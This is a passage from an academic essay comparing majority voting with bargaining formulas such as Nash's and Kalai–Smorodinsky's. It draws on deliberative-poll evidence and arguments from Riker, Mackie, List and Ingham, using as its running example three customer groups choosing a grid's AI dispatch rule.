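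Another possibility is to split a complicated dispute into separate issues. In the example of the grid's budget, group 1 wanted to spend £30 million more on reliability, group 2 wanted no extra spending, and group 3 wanted to spend £30 million more on emissions. If they vote on each amount separately, the median is zero both times, so they spend nothing extra, which is group 2's ideal. Yet groups 1 and 3 would both prefer to spend £15 million more on each. Splitting the budget gives a definite result only because it prevents the groups from voting on this package.

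List (2002) also discusses decisions whose parts constrain one another, as the clauses of a safety specification often do. Suppose the groups vote on each of three statements separately: the grid should keep its gas plants running, it should halve its gas use, and it cannot do both. Group 1 accepts the first and third statements, group 2 the first and second, and group 3 the second and third. Each group's view is consistent, but all three statements pass by two to one, so the specification would contain two requirements and a statement that they cannot both be met.

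### Evidence from deliberative polls

Mackie doubts that public deliberation on a pending issue often changes minds. Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues, are a way to check. Researchers interview a random sample of the public, send the participants balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small moderated groups, question panels of experts and policy makers, and then answer the original questions again.

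List and colleagues used nine such polls, covering thirteen issues, to test whether deliberation makes preferences more single-peaked. For each issue they found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings, and measured the share of participants it fitted. In the original grid example this share is two thirds, and after group 3 changes its mind it is 100%. Here are five of the thirteen results:

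| Issue | Participants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policies, SWEPCO (Texas) | 232 | 41% | 56% |
| Sharing tax revenue, New Haven | 132 | 52% | 80% |
| Airport expansion, New Haven | 132 | 77% | 81% |
| Head of state, Australia | 343 | 83% | 78% |
| Future of the monarchy, Britain | 258 | 65% | 65% |

The average increase across all thirteen issues was 10 percentage points. It was 14 points for the seven issues with the least public attention and practically zero for the three most prominent ones. List and colleagues expected this pattern, because people have already discussed prominent issues. If it holds more widely, deliberation should help more with a technical dispatch rule than with a familiar political quarrel.

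The participants' first choices became more divided on nine of the thirteen issues, so they did not simply come to want the same thing. In the SWEPCO poll, 103 people initially put wind and solar power first, far more than chose any other policy. After deliberating, 115 put energy conservation first and 65 put wind and solar first.

Part of the increase in the SWEPCO figures may also have come simply from people forming an opinion. The study counts anyone without a first choice as not having single-peaked preferences, and only 149 of the 232 participants had a first choice before the weekend, compared with 224 afterwards. Among those who had a first choice, the share fitting the best line fell from about 63% to 58%. This explanation does not account for the New Haven result on tax revenue, where the same share rose from about 57% to 82%.

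Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*, used the New Haven poll for an experiment to test whether the change came from the formal discussions or from the briefing papers and conversations at home. They randomly assigned small groups to discuss either the airport or tax revenue first, and questioned everyone again before the groups switched topics. The table shows the share of participants whose rankings of the tax options fitted the best line.

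| | Before the weekend | After the first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed tax revenue first (68 people) | 47% | 78% | 76% |
| Discussed the airport first (64 people) | 56% | 63% | 84% |

In each half of the sample, most of the increase came while people were discussing tax revenue, which is good evidence that the discussions caused it. The Condorcet winner also changed in both halves during that period, from state incentives for sharing revenue to voluntary agreements between towns. That counts against the worry that a discussion's outcome is a matter of luck, but it does not rule out steering, since both halves had read the same briefing papers.

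The formal discussions had little effect on how people ranked the airport options. Farrar and colleagues suggest this was because people had already thought about the airport. The region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport's expansion in the previous year but mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

### Did people really come to share a view of the issue?

The economist Jonathan Aldred replied to Dryzek and List in a comment, *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2004). He agreed that much of the conflict between the two fields is illusory, because people confuse social choice theory with the theory that individuals are rational and self-interested. But he disputed how Dryzek and List had used two of Arrow's conditions, the one requiring a method to handle all possible rankings and the independence condition. Dryzek and List (2004) responded that their account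 of independence had been ambiguous. They objected that his description of their overall proposal would give supporters of deliberation a bad excuse to ignore social choice theory.

Aldred also objected that many issues don't fit on one line. List replies that majorities can avoid cycles under weaker conditions. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that it is enough if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. But List acknowledges that it is harder to explain why discussion would produce these other patterns.

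Aldred also suggested that participants might just copy the rankings of politicians they trust. List and colleagues tested this by comparing participants who knew more about the issue at the end of the weekend with those who knew less. The share fitting the best line rose by 15 percentage points among the better informed and by 5 among the rest. This suggests that learning contributed to the change, although well-informed people may be better at recognising which rankings go with which party.

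The polls provide weaker evidence that people came to see an issue in the same way. Five of the Texas polls asked about the same four sources of electricity, but the best-fitting lines after discussion were not all the same:

- **SWEPCO and HL&P:** fossil fuels, renewables, conservation, buying power from elsewhere
- **CPL and SPS:** renewables, conservation, fossil fuels, buying power from elsewhere
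- **Entergy:** fossil fuels, conservation, renewables, buying power from elsewhere

List and colleagues suggested that people might arrange energy sources from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive. It is hard to see how that one idea could produce all three lines. List (2002) notes that preferences can be single-peaked even if people don't think about the issue in the same terms. Ottonelli and Porello (2012) critically examine the supposed agreement on those terms in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*.

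### No cycle to cure

Ingham's more damaging objection to the polling evidence is that the people Farrar and colleagues studied already had a Condorcet winner before they talked, so deliberation had no cycle to remove. Ingham compares this to testing a remedy on patients who don't have the illness. The objection applies equally to the larger study, since all thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner before and after discussion.

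List and colleagues would reply that they were looking for protection against cycles that might arise in other circumstances. Their simulations with 101 voters and three options show that a Condorcet winner becomes more likely as more voters fit one line. Earlier studies suggest that majority preferences are likely to be consistent if 75% of voters, or even fewer, fit one line. After discussion, only three of the thirteen issues had reached 75%. Deliberation may therefore make cycles less likely, but these polls include no case of it ending one.

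Ingham also points out that majority preferences can cycle even when people agree completely about what is at stake. The grid's customers might all accept that their budget dispute is about reliability and emissions, yet every plan could still lose to another. To prevent this, they would have to agree that only one dimension matters. Ingham allows that people might reduce several issues to one, as they do when they think in terms of left and right, but finds it mysterious why deliberation should lead them to do so. List (2002) had already conceded that agreeing on a single dimension is the most demanding step, because it often requires people to agree about values as well as facts.

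Some formal models give more hopeful results, but only under strong assumptions. List describes one by Perote-Peña and Piggins (2015), in which the options have a true order of merit and people sincerely report their beliefs about it. People who are right about a pair of options never change their minds about it, and they can persuade others whose rankings are similar enough to their own. If people will listen to those who disagree with them substantially, discussion followed by a vote can find the best option. But somebody has to arrange who talks to whom, and in what order. The model is also of little use if the grid's customers disagree because they want different things, since no ranking is then correct.

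### Talking before a bargain

Discussion would help bargainers too. List's definition does not exclude negotiation or self-interest, and bargainers also need to know what each rule would do. Suppose that, after learning about rule A's gas use, group 3 lowers its utility for A from 4 to 3 and raises its utility for B from 3 to 4. Nash's formula selects B both before and after the discussion, but the product of gains from B rises from 180 to 240. The product for the engineer's new rule E would be higher still, at 512. Bargainers may gain even more than voters from finding a rule like this, since each of them can refuse a deal.

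Agreement on a single line is mainly useful for voting. It removes cycles from majority preferences, whereas Nash's formula compares products of gains and so cannot produce a cycle with or without such agreement. A median vote also needs less information than the formula, because it uses only each group's favourite. Once the groups have settled on a line, none of them can gain by misreporting its favourite.

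Deliberation therefore weakens the case for replacing votes with bargains when a dispute can be reduced to one question, such as how much gas the grid should burn. It weakens that case less for the board that writes the specification, because the board's choices can rarely be reduced this way.

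## Whether a vote needs a popular will to have authority

Mackie, Dryzek and List argue against Riker that votes can show what people want, at least under good conditions. Other theorists accept that majority preferences may often cycle, but deny that votes therefore lose their authority. A decision has authority if people who dislike it still have a reason to go along with it. The case for bargaining relied on the assumption that votes could get authority only from a popular will, but these theorists propose other sources.

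### Cycles as a reason for losers to stay

Pluralists in political science hold that democracies are more stable when people's loyalties cut across one another. As Mackie explains, if family, job, religion and party all divide people along the same line, compromise between the two sides is difficult. Someone with mixed loyalties might lose many votes as an environmentalist but win others as a Republican. Nicholas Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, noticed that the patterns of preference pluralists consider stabilising are essentially those that produce unstable majorities. He therefore argued that cycles help democracy to survive by giving losers hope.

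Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, proves part of this by showing that if majority preferences form a cycle, no voter loses every comparison between two options. A voter who lost every comparison would have a ranking exactly opposite to the majority's, and because one person's ranking contains no cycle, the majority's could not either. On the grid, group 2 loses only the comparison between A and B, group 3 only the one between B and C, and group 1 only the one between C and A. If groups 1 and 2 both ranked the rules A, B, C and group 3 ranked them C, B, A, there would be no cycle, and group 3 would lose every comparison. Riker's populist could find a clear popular will in those rankings, yet group 3 would have less reason to accept the result than any group has in the cycle.

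But losers can have hope even without cycles. In one of Miller's examples, three voters have different favourites but share a second choice. The majority preferences don't form a cycle, yet each voter wins some comparisons and loses others. Mackie adds that majorities change for ordinary reasons, such as a recession or a failed policy.

Mackie's main objection is that cycles wide enough to give every minority hope would also let extreme policies win. Miller's argument is also about why losers put up with a system, which is not quite the same as whether they should, and it applies only to decisions that come up again. If the grid's operator builds its controller around rule C and keeps it for twenty years, group 1 can take little comfort in knowing that majorities prefer B to C.

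### Votes as evidence of the common good

Riker assumed that populists think a vote defines the popular will. The philosopher Jules Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn replied in *Democracy and social choice* (1986) that a populist can instead treat a vote as fallible evidence about the common good, much as a trial provides evidence of guilt without making anybody guilty.

*Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges* (Schwartzberg, 2015) recounts that the philosopher Joshua Cohen developed this idea in the same year, after serving as discussant for Coleman's paper. Cohen allowed that Riker might be right about a general will defined purely by a procedure, but could think of no theorist who believed in one. Rousseau, whom Riker treated as the model populist, wrote that a vote against him proves "merely that I was in error" (quoted by Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*).

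If the options have a correct ranking, that ranking contains no cycle. So when majority votes form a cycle, at least one of the majorities must be mistaken. The cycle is then a fault in the evidence, which doesn't show that there is no correct ranking.

How good a vote is as evidence depends on how likely the voters are to be right. Suppose all the grid's customers want as few blackouts as possible, and they vote on which of two controllers would cause fewer. If each has a 55% chance of being right and they judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time with 101 customers and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,001. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. If each customer has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority of 1,001 is almost certain to be wrong. Cohen thought that voters' competence depends partly on public institutions, and that we should judge those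 institutions partly by whether they lead people to vote on the common good instead of their private interests.

Mackie thinks this reply corrects Riker's picture of populism but does not defeat his argument. A follower of Riker could accept that one option is best and still doubt that voting identifies it. If the person who writes the agenda can get any option adopted, the voters' good judgment is wasted. The reply therefore works only if there is also evidence that cycles and manipulation are rare or do little harm.

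Mackie also doubts that finding the truth is why we respect votes. Suppose most customers wrongly believe that one controller is safer, and a minority rightly believes that the other is. Somebody has to decide, but the customers can't leave it to whoever is right, because they disagree about who that is. Mackie would follow the majority out of respect for the judgments of free and equal people.

Equal respect could also justify a vote among rules A, B and C, where the groups disagree because they want different things. But Riker's doubts partly apply to this justification too. An agenda setter who can steer the result has more influence than everyone else, even though each ballot counts the same. Mackie suggests giving people equal access to the agenda if manipulation turns out to be a serious problem.

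### Choices that come with reasons

The political scientists John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn are more sympathetic to the impossibility theorems. In *Social Choice Defended*, a chapter of their 2014 book *Social Choice and Legitimacy*, they argue that the theorems' conditions are desirable and apply to many real decisions. But they conclude in the book that government can still be legitimate if those in charge explain their choices. When majorities cycle, adding up preferences doesn't settle the decision, so those in charge need a good justification for the option they choose.

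The law professor Jennifer Nou explains what counts as a justification in *The Possible Dream*, her review of the book. A justification starts from a principle that compares options two at a time. Each step must be consistent with the principle and follow from the steps before it, and the decision makers must explain why they left out the other options.

Suppose the operator's principle is to prefer whatever most groups prefer. It could defend rule A by saying that it first considered B, replaced B with A because most groups prefer A, and left out C because most groups prefer B to C. It could not defend rule D, the clumsy version of A, in this way. D beats only B, so the operator would have to say that it started with B and replaced it with D. Neither B nor D beats A, so the operator would have no reason to give for leaving A out. This fits Patty and Penn's general result that at least one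 choice can always be justified, though not every choice can.

The operator could defend B or C as easily as A by starting at a different point in the cycle. The reasons show that a choice is not absurd, but they don't show group 1 why it should get C, with a utility of 1, instead of A, with a utility of 10.

A more serious difficulty is that *Social Choice and Legitimacy* gives no guidance on what the principle should be. Nou mentions increasing wealth and following the preference of a supermajority as possibilities. The operator might equally choose maximising the Nash product and use that to justify rule B. So although Patty and Penn's theory shows how a decision can be legitimate without a popular will, it gives no general reason to prefer votes to bargains.

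Nou finds the theory most persuasive for government agencies, which American law requires to give their reasons when they act. The board that writes the grid's specification is in a similar position. It could publish its principle, the rules it rejected and why it rejected them, without having to claim that the customers as a body wanted the result.

### Control without a single will

Sean Ingham argues in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy* (2016) that the people can have control over an issue without having a will about it. He is replying to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued in 1942 that the people do not rule, partly because most citizens have no definite opinion on most issues. Ingham compares the people to an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank, who therefore does whatever the autocrat wants. The autocrat finds monetary policy dull and usually has no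 opinion about it. Ingham argues that he still controls it, because if he came to want a particular policy, the banker would adopt it.

Majorities that want conflicting things are a harder case than an autocrat who wants nothing in particular. Ingham (2016), in *Social Choice and Popular Control*, gives a precise sense in which majorities can have control even when the core is empty, meaning that whatever the policy, some majority would replace it. A simple model illustrates how this can happen even if officials only redistribute money. His later book, *Rule by Multiple Majorities* (2019), develops this account of popular control.

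The grid shows how several majorities might have control at once. Suppose the board would adopt any rule that two groups both made a condition of their votes. Groups 1 and 3 could then obtain A, groups 1 and 2 could obtain B, and groups 2 and 3 could obtain C. Two majorities could never obtain different rules at the same time, because any two majorities overlap, as *Complexities of Majority Voting* notes, and the group in both can make only one rule its condition. So the customers can have a good deal of control over the board even though no rule counts as what they want.

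Only majorities have this control, so group 2 cannot block rule A by itself. Citizens may also get their opinions from the people they are supposed to control. Ingham argues that this is compatible with popular rule unless some group dominates public opinion, and sees no reason to expect such domination where politics is truly competitive. A grid operator that is its customers' only source of information about dispatch rules might come close to dominating their opinions.

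In his 2013 paper, Ingham argues that doubts about the popular will should trouble supporters of elections, including Riker, more than supporters of referendums, which is almost the opposite of what Riker concluded. Citizens who vote on laws themselves are like a taxi driver, who is still in control of the car even if he keeps changing his mind and drives in circles. Citizens who only elect officials are like a passenger, who controls where the car goes only if the driver would take him wherever he wanted. If the people have no consistent will, it is hard to say what it would mean for officials to follow it.

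Ingham concedes that this kind of control may not be very attractive, since a driver who goes in circles doesn't get anywhere. He tentatively suggests that people with inconsistent preferences are still better off making their own decisions than leaving them to others whose interests may conflict with theirs. He also sees some value in giving each member of an assembly an equal share of control.

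### What the threat of removal can achieve

Riker fell back on the claim that elections are worthwhile if voters can remove officials. Ingham shows how little this requires with an example in which an incumbent loses office only if a challenger wins a majority and a hundred dice all come up six. Voters could remove the incumbent, but this would be so unlikely that no incumbent would worry about it.

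We could repair Riker's standard by requiring that any majority be able to remove an official with certainty. Ingham then imagines a country where anyone may run for office but only members of a privileged class do. They all sincerely hold the same view of good policy, which most other citizens reject, and none of them cares about holding office for its own sake. Voters can dismiss them as often as they like, but the replacements will do the same things. On the grid, every candidate for the board might be an engineer who believes reliability comes first. The customers could elect a new board each year and still get rule A every time.

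Governments sometimes adopt policies that ignore what citizens want, as when Spain supported the invasion of Iraq although a large majority of its citizens opposed it. It is natural to call such policies undemocratic, but Riker's standard gives no reason to do so. He also can't easily object that they ignore what citizens want, because he rejects the idea of a popular will.

Riker's opponents have to say what responding to citizens would mean, which is also difficult. Ingham notes that any rule for responding to citizens that covers cases without a Condorcet winner has at least one of three faults. It treats citizens unequally, it sometimes picks a policy that everyone likes less than another, or it sometimes drops a policy for a rival just after the policy has gained support against that rival.

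In *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, a chapter of *Democracy Defended*, Mackie objects that Riker's liberalism amounts to removing officials at random. He argues that if voters' choices mean nothing, officials have no reason to please voters. He adds that Riker can't justify the threat of removal without appealing to a popular will or a public good, though Riker claimed to need neither.

Dowding answers the charge of randomness against Riker by arguing that bad conduct need only make dismissal more likely. Suppose a board member has a 30% chance of losing her seat if she is honest and a 50% chance if she takes bribes. Voters will often treat her unfairly, but honesty still improves her chances of keeping her seat. Dowding expects that voters can tell good politicians from bad ones, and that corrupt politicians will imitate honest ones to stay in office.

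This defence works well for bribery, which nearly all voters oppose, but not for the choice among rules A, B and C. Majorities cycle among those rules, so two of the three groups have a reason to vote the board out whichever it picks. The threat of removal therefore gives the board no reason to pick one over another. It might still deter the board from adopting rule D, which gives all three groups a reason to object.

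Mackie treats any correlation between officials' conduct and their dismissal as support for populism. Dowding sees no reason to, and he is right that voters can punish bribery without having a collective view on everything else. But the correlation exists only if election results carry some information about what voters think of their officials. Riker can therefore keep his fallback only if he gives up the claim that we can learn nothing from votes.

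### The same test for a bargain

The argument for bargaining faces a dilemma. If a decision has authority only when it expresses a popular will, then rule B has none, even though it has the largest product of gains. The customers as a body do not want a product of 180, and two of the three groups prefer rule A. If a decision can have authority without a popular will, then Riker's attack on the popular will does not undermine the authority of votes. Votes might deserve respect because they treat people as equals or give them control over what happens to them.

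A supporter of bargaining could drop the argument about the popular will and object only to manipulation, since agenda control makes voters unequal. The objection is reasonable, but it favours bargaining only if bargains are harder to manipulate than votes.

The best answer to the dilemma is that a bargain gets its authority from the parties themselves. Each of them gains from it or has agreed to it, and neither fact depends on what the people want as a body. Buchanan and Tullock defended unanimity in this way.

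Mutual gain alone doesn't distinguish bargains from votes. In the original example, all three rules leave every group better off than no deployment, so whichever one wins a vote passes the test, just as Nash's choice does. When group 2 would do better without the system than under rule A, the power to refuse an agreement would protect it, but so would limiting the vote to rules that every group prefers to no deployment.

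Consent is a more promising source of authority, but someone has to give it. Dowding describes a house sale in which the seller would accept as little as £280,000, the buyer would pay up to £300,000, and they settle on £290,000. If we measure their gains in pounds, Nash's formula gives the same price, because each side gains £10,000. Someone who knew both limits could have calculated that price before the two met. But the seller has to hand over the keys because she agreed to sell, not because of the calculation.

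Even real agreement has limited force because, as Dowding points out, not all bargains are fair, and what people accept depends on their situation. Someone may buy beer instead of champagne only because champagne is too expensive. If group 2 can't keep its homes warm without the new system, it might agree to almost any rule, so its agreement would be weak evidence that the rule treats it well.

### Who agrees to a calculated bargain?

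Consent gives a bargain authority only if actual parties understand the terms, can refuse them and choose to accept. The three groups on the grid are only categories of customers, and nobody can sign for group 2 unless its members have appointed someone. They would probably do that by voting, and they may disagree about what to accept. If Riker's argument deprives votes of authority, it also undermines an elected representative's claim to speak for group 2. The customers could instead each agree individually, but then any one of several million could hold up the deal.

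A computer can avoid these problems by estimating everyone's utilities and finding the rule with the largest Nash product. The result is a prediction about which agreement would suit the parties, or a recommendation about which would be fair to them, but the parties haven't agreed to it. It also depends on the estimates. If rule A is really worth 5 to group 2 instead of the estimated 2, its product is 200, which beats rule B's 180. In a negotiation, group 2 could correct the mistake by saying that it minds rule A less than estimated.

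The calculated bargain is therefore in much the same position as a vote in Cohen's theory. Cohen's populist treats a vote as fallible evidence about a common good that exists independently of the vote, and the calculation is likewise fallible evidence about an agreement that nobody has made. The evidence may be good enough for a board to use in finding a rule that all three groups can live with. But if it then imposes that rule, the board needs a further reason why the customers should accept it, such as that the formula is fair or that an elected board chose the rule.

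The customers could give such a reason by agreeing in advance to accept whatever the formula picks. That would be real consent, as long as they understood the formula and could have refused it. But they could also agree in advance to accept a majority vote, so consent to a procedure doesn't favour bargaining either.

Consent gives bargaining a clearer advantage when the parties are few and organised. A grid operator, a hospital network and a large factory could negotiate who loses power first in a shortage, and each could walk away. If they sign, each has a reason to keep to the terms, whether or not a popular will exists. The agreement does not bind the households on the same grid, who had no part in the talks and may lose power sooner because of it.

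## Whether bargaining gives one answer that is not arbitrary

Even if a calculated bargain gets no authority from consent, it may be less arbitrary than a vote. Riker called votes arbitrary because when people's preferences form a cycle, they do not favour any one option, so the outcome depends on the agenda. A formula that always gives the same outcome for the same preferences might avoid this objection.

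Mackie replied to Riker that Arrow's arguments apply to markets as well as to votes. Arrow thought so too. Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, quotes Arrow's statement that "the distinction between voting and the market mechanism will be disregarded". Arrow later added that markets satisfy his independence condition, so they cannot produce a consistent collective ranking. Some economists, including Peter Boettke, still treat the theorem as an objection to economic planning but not to markets. They argue that planners need a collective ranking before they start, while traders do not. Denis answers that such a ranking could only result from the plan or the market, and that Arrow's proof mentions neither.

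Making deals instead of casting votes does not by itself exempt bargaining from Arrow's theorem. But the theorem covers methods that use only rankings, while bargaining formulas also use utilities and a disagreement point. This extra information could make the outcome less arbitrary, provided that different reasonable formulas give the same outcome.

### Three formulas and three lotteries

If the groups on the grid have to adopt one of the three rules outright, majority voting produces a cycle, but Rule B is best by all three formulas. It has the largest product of gains, 180, and the largest sum, 19. The Kalai–Smorodinsky standard compares the rules by the smallest fraction of its largest possible gain that any group gets. That fraction is 30% under B, 20% under A and 10% under C.

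The agreement ends once the groups can choose a lottery over the rules, as the theorems of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky assume.

| Formula | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest product (Nash) | 9% | 70% | 21% | 5.3 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Equal fractions (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Largest sum | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6 | 10 | 3 |

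The last row is the easiest to check. The three rules have sums of 16, 19 and 16, and a lottery's sum is an average of these, so nothing has a higher sum than choosing B with certainty.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution compares each group's gain with its largest possible gain, which is 10 for every group here. An equal lottery gives each group 17/3, or about 57% of that. If group 1's utility is multiplied by 17, group 2's by 11 and group 3's by 20, the total is 272 under each rule, and therefore under every lottery over the rules. A lottery that raises one group's utility must therefore lower another's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the groups the same chances as drawing one of them by lot and adopting its favourite rule.

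Nash's lottery takes more work. Divide each group's utility from rule A by its expected utility from the lottery, and add the results:

10/5.33 + 2/8.24 + 4/4.53 = 3

The sums for B and C are also 3. If one of these sums were above 3, moving a little probability to that rule would raise some groups' utilities by more, in percentage terms, than it lowered the others', and the product would grow. Since all three sums are 3, no such move increases the product.

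The choice of formula matters a lot to the groups. Group 2 gets 10 under the largest sum and 5.7 under equal fractions, while group 3 gets 3 under the first and 5.7 under the second. Applying the formulas to the choice among their three lotteries doesn't settle which formula to use, because each one selects its own lottery. If the groups voted on the formula, groups 1 and 2 would both choose the largest sum, but someone who turned to bargaining because votes are arbitrary can hardly rely on that vote.

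### Choosing between axioms

Nash proved that only one formula satisfies his axioms, which may seem to settle the matter. But other formulas satisfy other attractive axioms. Kıbrıs also describes the egalitarian rule, which gives every party the same gain. Here is how four formulas do on three properties:

| Formula | Ignores the units of each party's utility | Satisfies Nash's independence | New options never hurt anyone |
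|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Only in some cases |
| Egalitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest sum | No | Yes | No |

One kind of formula has all three properties, but it gives a single party everything it can get and leaves the others at the disagreement point.

A uniqueness theorem identifies the only formula that satisfies a set of axioms, but it doesn't establish which axioms to accept, and Kıbrıs notes that different negotiations may call for different ones. Voting methods have uniqueness theorems too, such as the one for the Borda count cited in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022). So if votes are arbitrary because there are several defensible voting methods, bargains are arbitrary too, because there are several defensible formulas.

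Moore and colleagues present a family of formulas that differ only in a number setting how heavily inequality is penalised. At 0 the formula maximises the sum of utilities, at 1 it maximises the product, and as the number grows it approaches maximising the utility of the worst-off group alone. On the grid, the chance of rule B is 100% at 0, about 70% at 1 and about 51% at 2, and it approaches one third as the number rises further. The groups' utilities do not determine this number, so somebody has to choose it.

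The choice between the sum and the product does not always affect the result. When Moore and colleagues generated scenarios with random benefits, the two formulas picked different proposals about 17% of the time if benefits could range from 1 to 101, but less than 1% of the time if the only possible benefits were 1, 51 and 101. That the formulas usually agree gives us no reason to prefer bargaining to voting, because Mackie defends voting methods on the same ground.

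### How Nash's formula gets around Arrow's theorem

Bargaining formulas use cardinal utilities, but in 1970 Amartya Sen proved that these alone are not enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. "Cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons", he wrote, in a line that Baccelli quotes. Sen let the collective ranking depend on each person's cardinal utilities, but did not allow any comparison between one person's scale and another's. He also kept a version of Arrow's independence condition, in which the collective ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.

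In the grid, group 3 rates rule A at 4 and rule B at 3, but the zero and the unit of its scale are arbitrary, so the small gap doesn't show that the preference is slight. If we subtract 3 from all the group's utilities and multiply the results by 10, A is worth 10 and B is worth 0, and the numbers describe exactly the same preferences. A method that uses only the utilities of A and B must treat the two descriptions alike, so the only information it can use is that group 3 prefers A. The method therefore depends only on rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies.

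We need a third option for comparison to tell that the preference is slight. Not deploying is worth 0 to group 3 on the original scale and −30 on the new one. On both scales, the gap between A and B is a quarter of the gap between A and not deploying. Nash's formula uses the disagreement point for this comparison.

As a result, the formula's ranking of two rules can change when only the disagreement point changes. Suppose today's grid operators start using less gas, so that going without the AI system is worth 2.8 to group 3 instead of 0.

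| | Product when no deployment is worth 0 to group 3 | Product when it is worth 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 80 | 24 |
| Rule B | 180 | 12 |
| Rule C | 50 | 36 |

The ranking of the rules has reversed, although no group has changed its mind about any of them. Rule B falls to last place because it now gives group 3 a gain of only 0.2. This violates Arrow's independence condition, though it may be a sensible response to the change.

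Like bargaining, the Borda count gets around Arrow's theorem by giving up this condition. But when comparing two options, the Borda count relies on every other option on the list, while Nash's formula relies on only one other.

Nash's independence is a different condition from Arrow's, despite the shared name. Arrow's condition keeps the list of options fixed and asks what happens when people's preferences change. Nash's keeps their preferences fixed and asks what happens when the list gets shorter. A method can satisfy either one without the other:

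- **Pairwise majority voting** satisfies Arrow's condition but, when there is a cycle, not Nash's.
- **Nash's formula** satisfies Nash's condition, because the rule with the largest product still has the largest product after a losing rule drops out. It violates Arrow's, as the example with 2.8 shows.
- **The Borda count** violates both.

Nash's formula is therefore more consistent than majority voting in one respect and less consistent in another.

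A defender of the formula could say that the disagreement point is part of the measuring scale instead of a third option. Baccelli describes a result that supports this view. Suppose each person's scale has a fixed zero and every option is worth more than zero. Then we can satisfy Sen's version of independence, without assuming that people share a common unit, by raising each person's utility to a power that sets that person's weight and ranking options by the product. With some further technical assumptions, only methods of this kind satisfy it. This is a better argument for the product than Nash's original theorem, because it also explains what is wrong with the alternatives. The sum depends on the units, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on each party's favourite option.

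The argument still does not determine the weights. It also relies on a form of independence, and in the experiments of Davies and colleagues almost nobody's judgments satisfied Arrow's stricter version.

Baccelli concludes more broadly that every method of this kind compares something between people. Nash's formula compares proportional changes in utility rather than amounts. When it ranks B above A, it weighs the percentage losses of groups 1 and 3 against the percentage gain of group 2. The mathematics makes this comparison possible, but it does not show that equal proportions deserve equal weight.

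### Bargaining from rankings alone

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 how much two-party bargaining depends on cardinal utilities. As Kıbrıs explains, when there are infinitely many possible agreements, a formula that uses only the two parties' rankings of them must either always give one particular party everything it can get or always choose disagreement.

Suppose two groups are dividing £1 million, and each wants as much as possible. If group 1 gets a share *s*, we could record the groups' utilities as *s* and 1 − *s*. We could also record them as √*s* and 1 − √*s*, because each group's utility still rises with its share. Either way, the utilities add up to 1 and disagreement gives both groups 0, so a formula that uses only these utilities must pick the same pair of numbers in both cases.

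Suppose the formula gives each group a value of one half. On the first scale, group 1 gets £500,000. On the second, √*s* is one half, so *s* is a quarter and group 1 gets £250,000. But the groups' rankings are the same on both scales, so a formula based on rankings should divide the money the same way. The same contradiction arises for every division except those that give one group the whole million.

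This is close to Arrow's result for voting, which left dictatorship as the only method, but it applies more narrowly. Many formulas based on rankings exist when the number of options is finite. For three parties, Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik found a reasonable one even with infinitely many options, and later authors extended it to larger groups. So the result doesn't rule out bargaining from rankings among the grid's three groups, but two parties dividing money need some measure of how strongly they feel, or other information beyond their rankings.

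### What a veto does to a cycle

Bargaining seems to have a clearer advantage over majority voting in avoiding cycles. If every group has a veto, the grid's cycle cannot start, because any move from one rule to another would hurt some group.

But the veto doesn't determine which rule is best. All three rules are stable once they are in force, and so is every lottery over them, because switching from one to another would make at least one group worse off. The veto therefore replaces the cycle with an unlimited number of stable outcomes. If every group prefers all of them to no deployment, the groups may keep whichever one they agree to first. So the order of proposals can matter here too, and the winner is harder to replace afterwards.

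The veto also protects whatever is already in place, even if nobody would have chosen it. Suppose the grid already runs under rule D, the clumsy version of A, which gives the groups utilities of 9, 1 and 3.5. All three groups would agree to replace it with A, but Group 1 would refuse to move to B or C, because its utility would fall from 9 to 6 or 1.

Nash's formula produces the same bias towards the existing rule if D is what the groups get when they fail to agree. When gains are measured from D, the lottery with the largest product gives rule A a 97% chance, B 1% and C 2%. When gains were measured from no deployment, A had only a 9% chance. The groups' preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from history. Riker complained that the agenda can decide a vote when preferences do not, and here an earlier decision has much the same effect.

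Voters can also prevent cycles with a veto, and Mackie mentions that suitable unanimity and supermajority requirements do so. With three options, requiring more than two thirds of the votes for any change is enough. Every majority on the grid is exactly two thirds, so none could replace the rule in force. This requirement would favour the existing rule just as a bargain does, since both prevent cycles by making change harder.

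### Deals that leave someone out

In Nash's model, the parties either all agree or end up at the disagreement point. Real parties can often do better by making a deal with only some of the others. The question is then whether the core is empty, meaning that for every possible outcome, some group could do better by making its own deal.

The simplest example is dividing the AI system's yearly savings of £30 million among three groups by majority vote, so that any two groups can decide how to share the money. A division is in the core only if each pair of groups gets at least £30 million between them, because otherwise that pair would take the whole sum. The totals for the three pairs must therefore add up to at least £90 million. This counts each group twice, so the three groups would need at least £45 million. They have only £30 million, so the core is empty.

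This problem can arise without voting. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, people affected by pollution and similar harms will reach an efficient agreement, whoever has the legal rights at the start. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen offered a counterexample in which smoke from two factories harms a laundry and the factories are not liable for the damage. The table below gives the profits of each possible combination of firms.

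| Firms acting together | Profit ($ thousand) |
|---|---|
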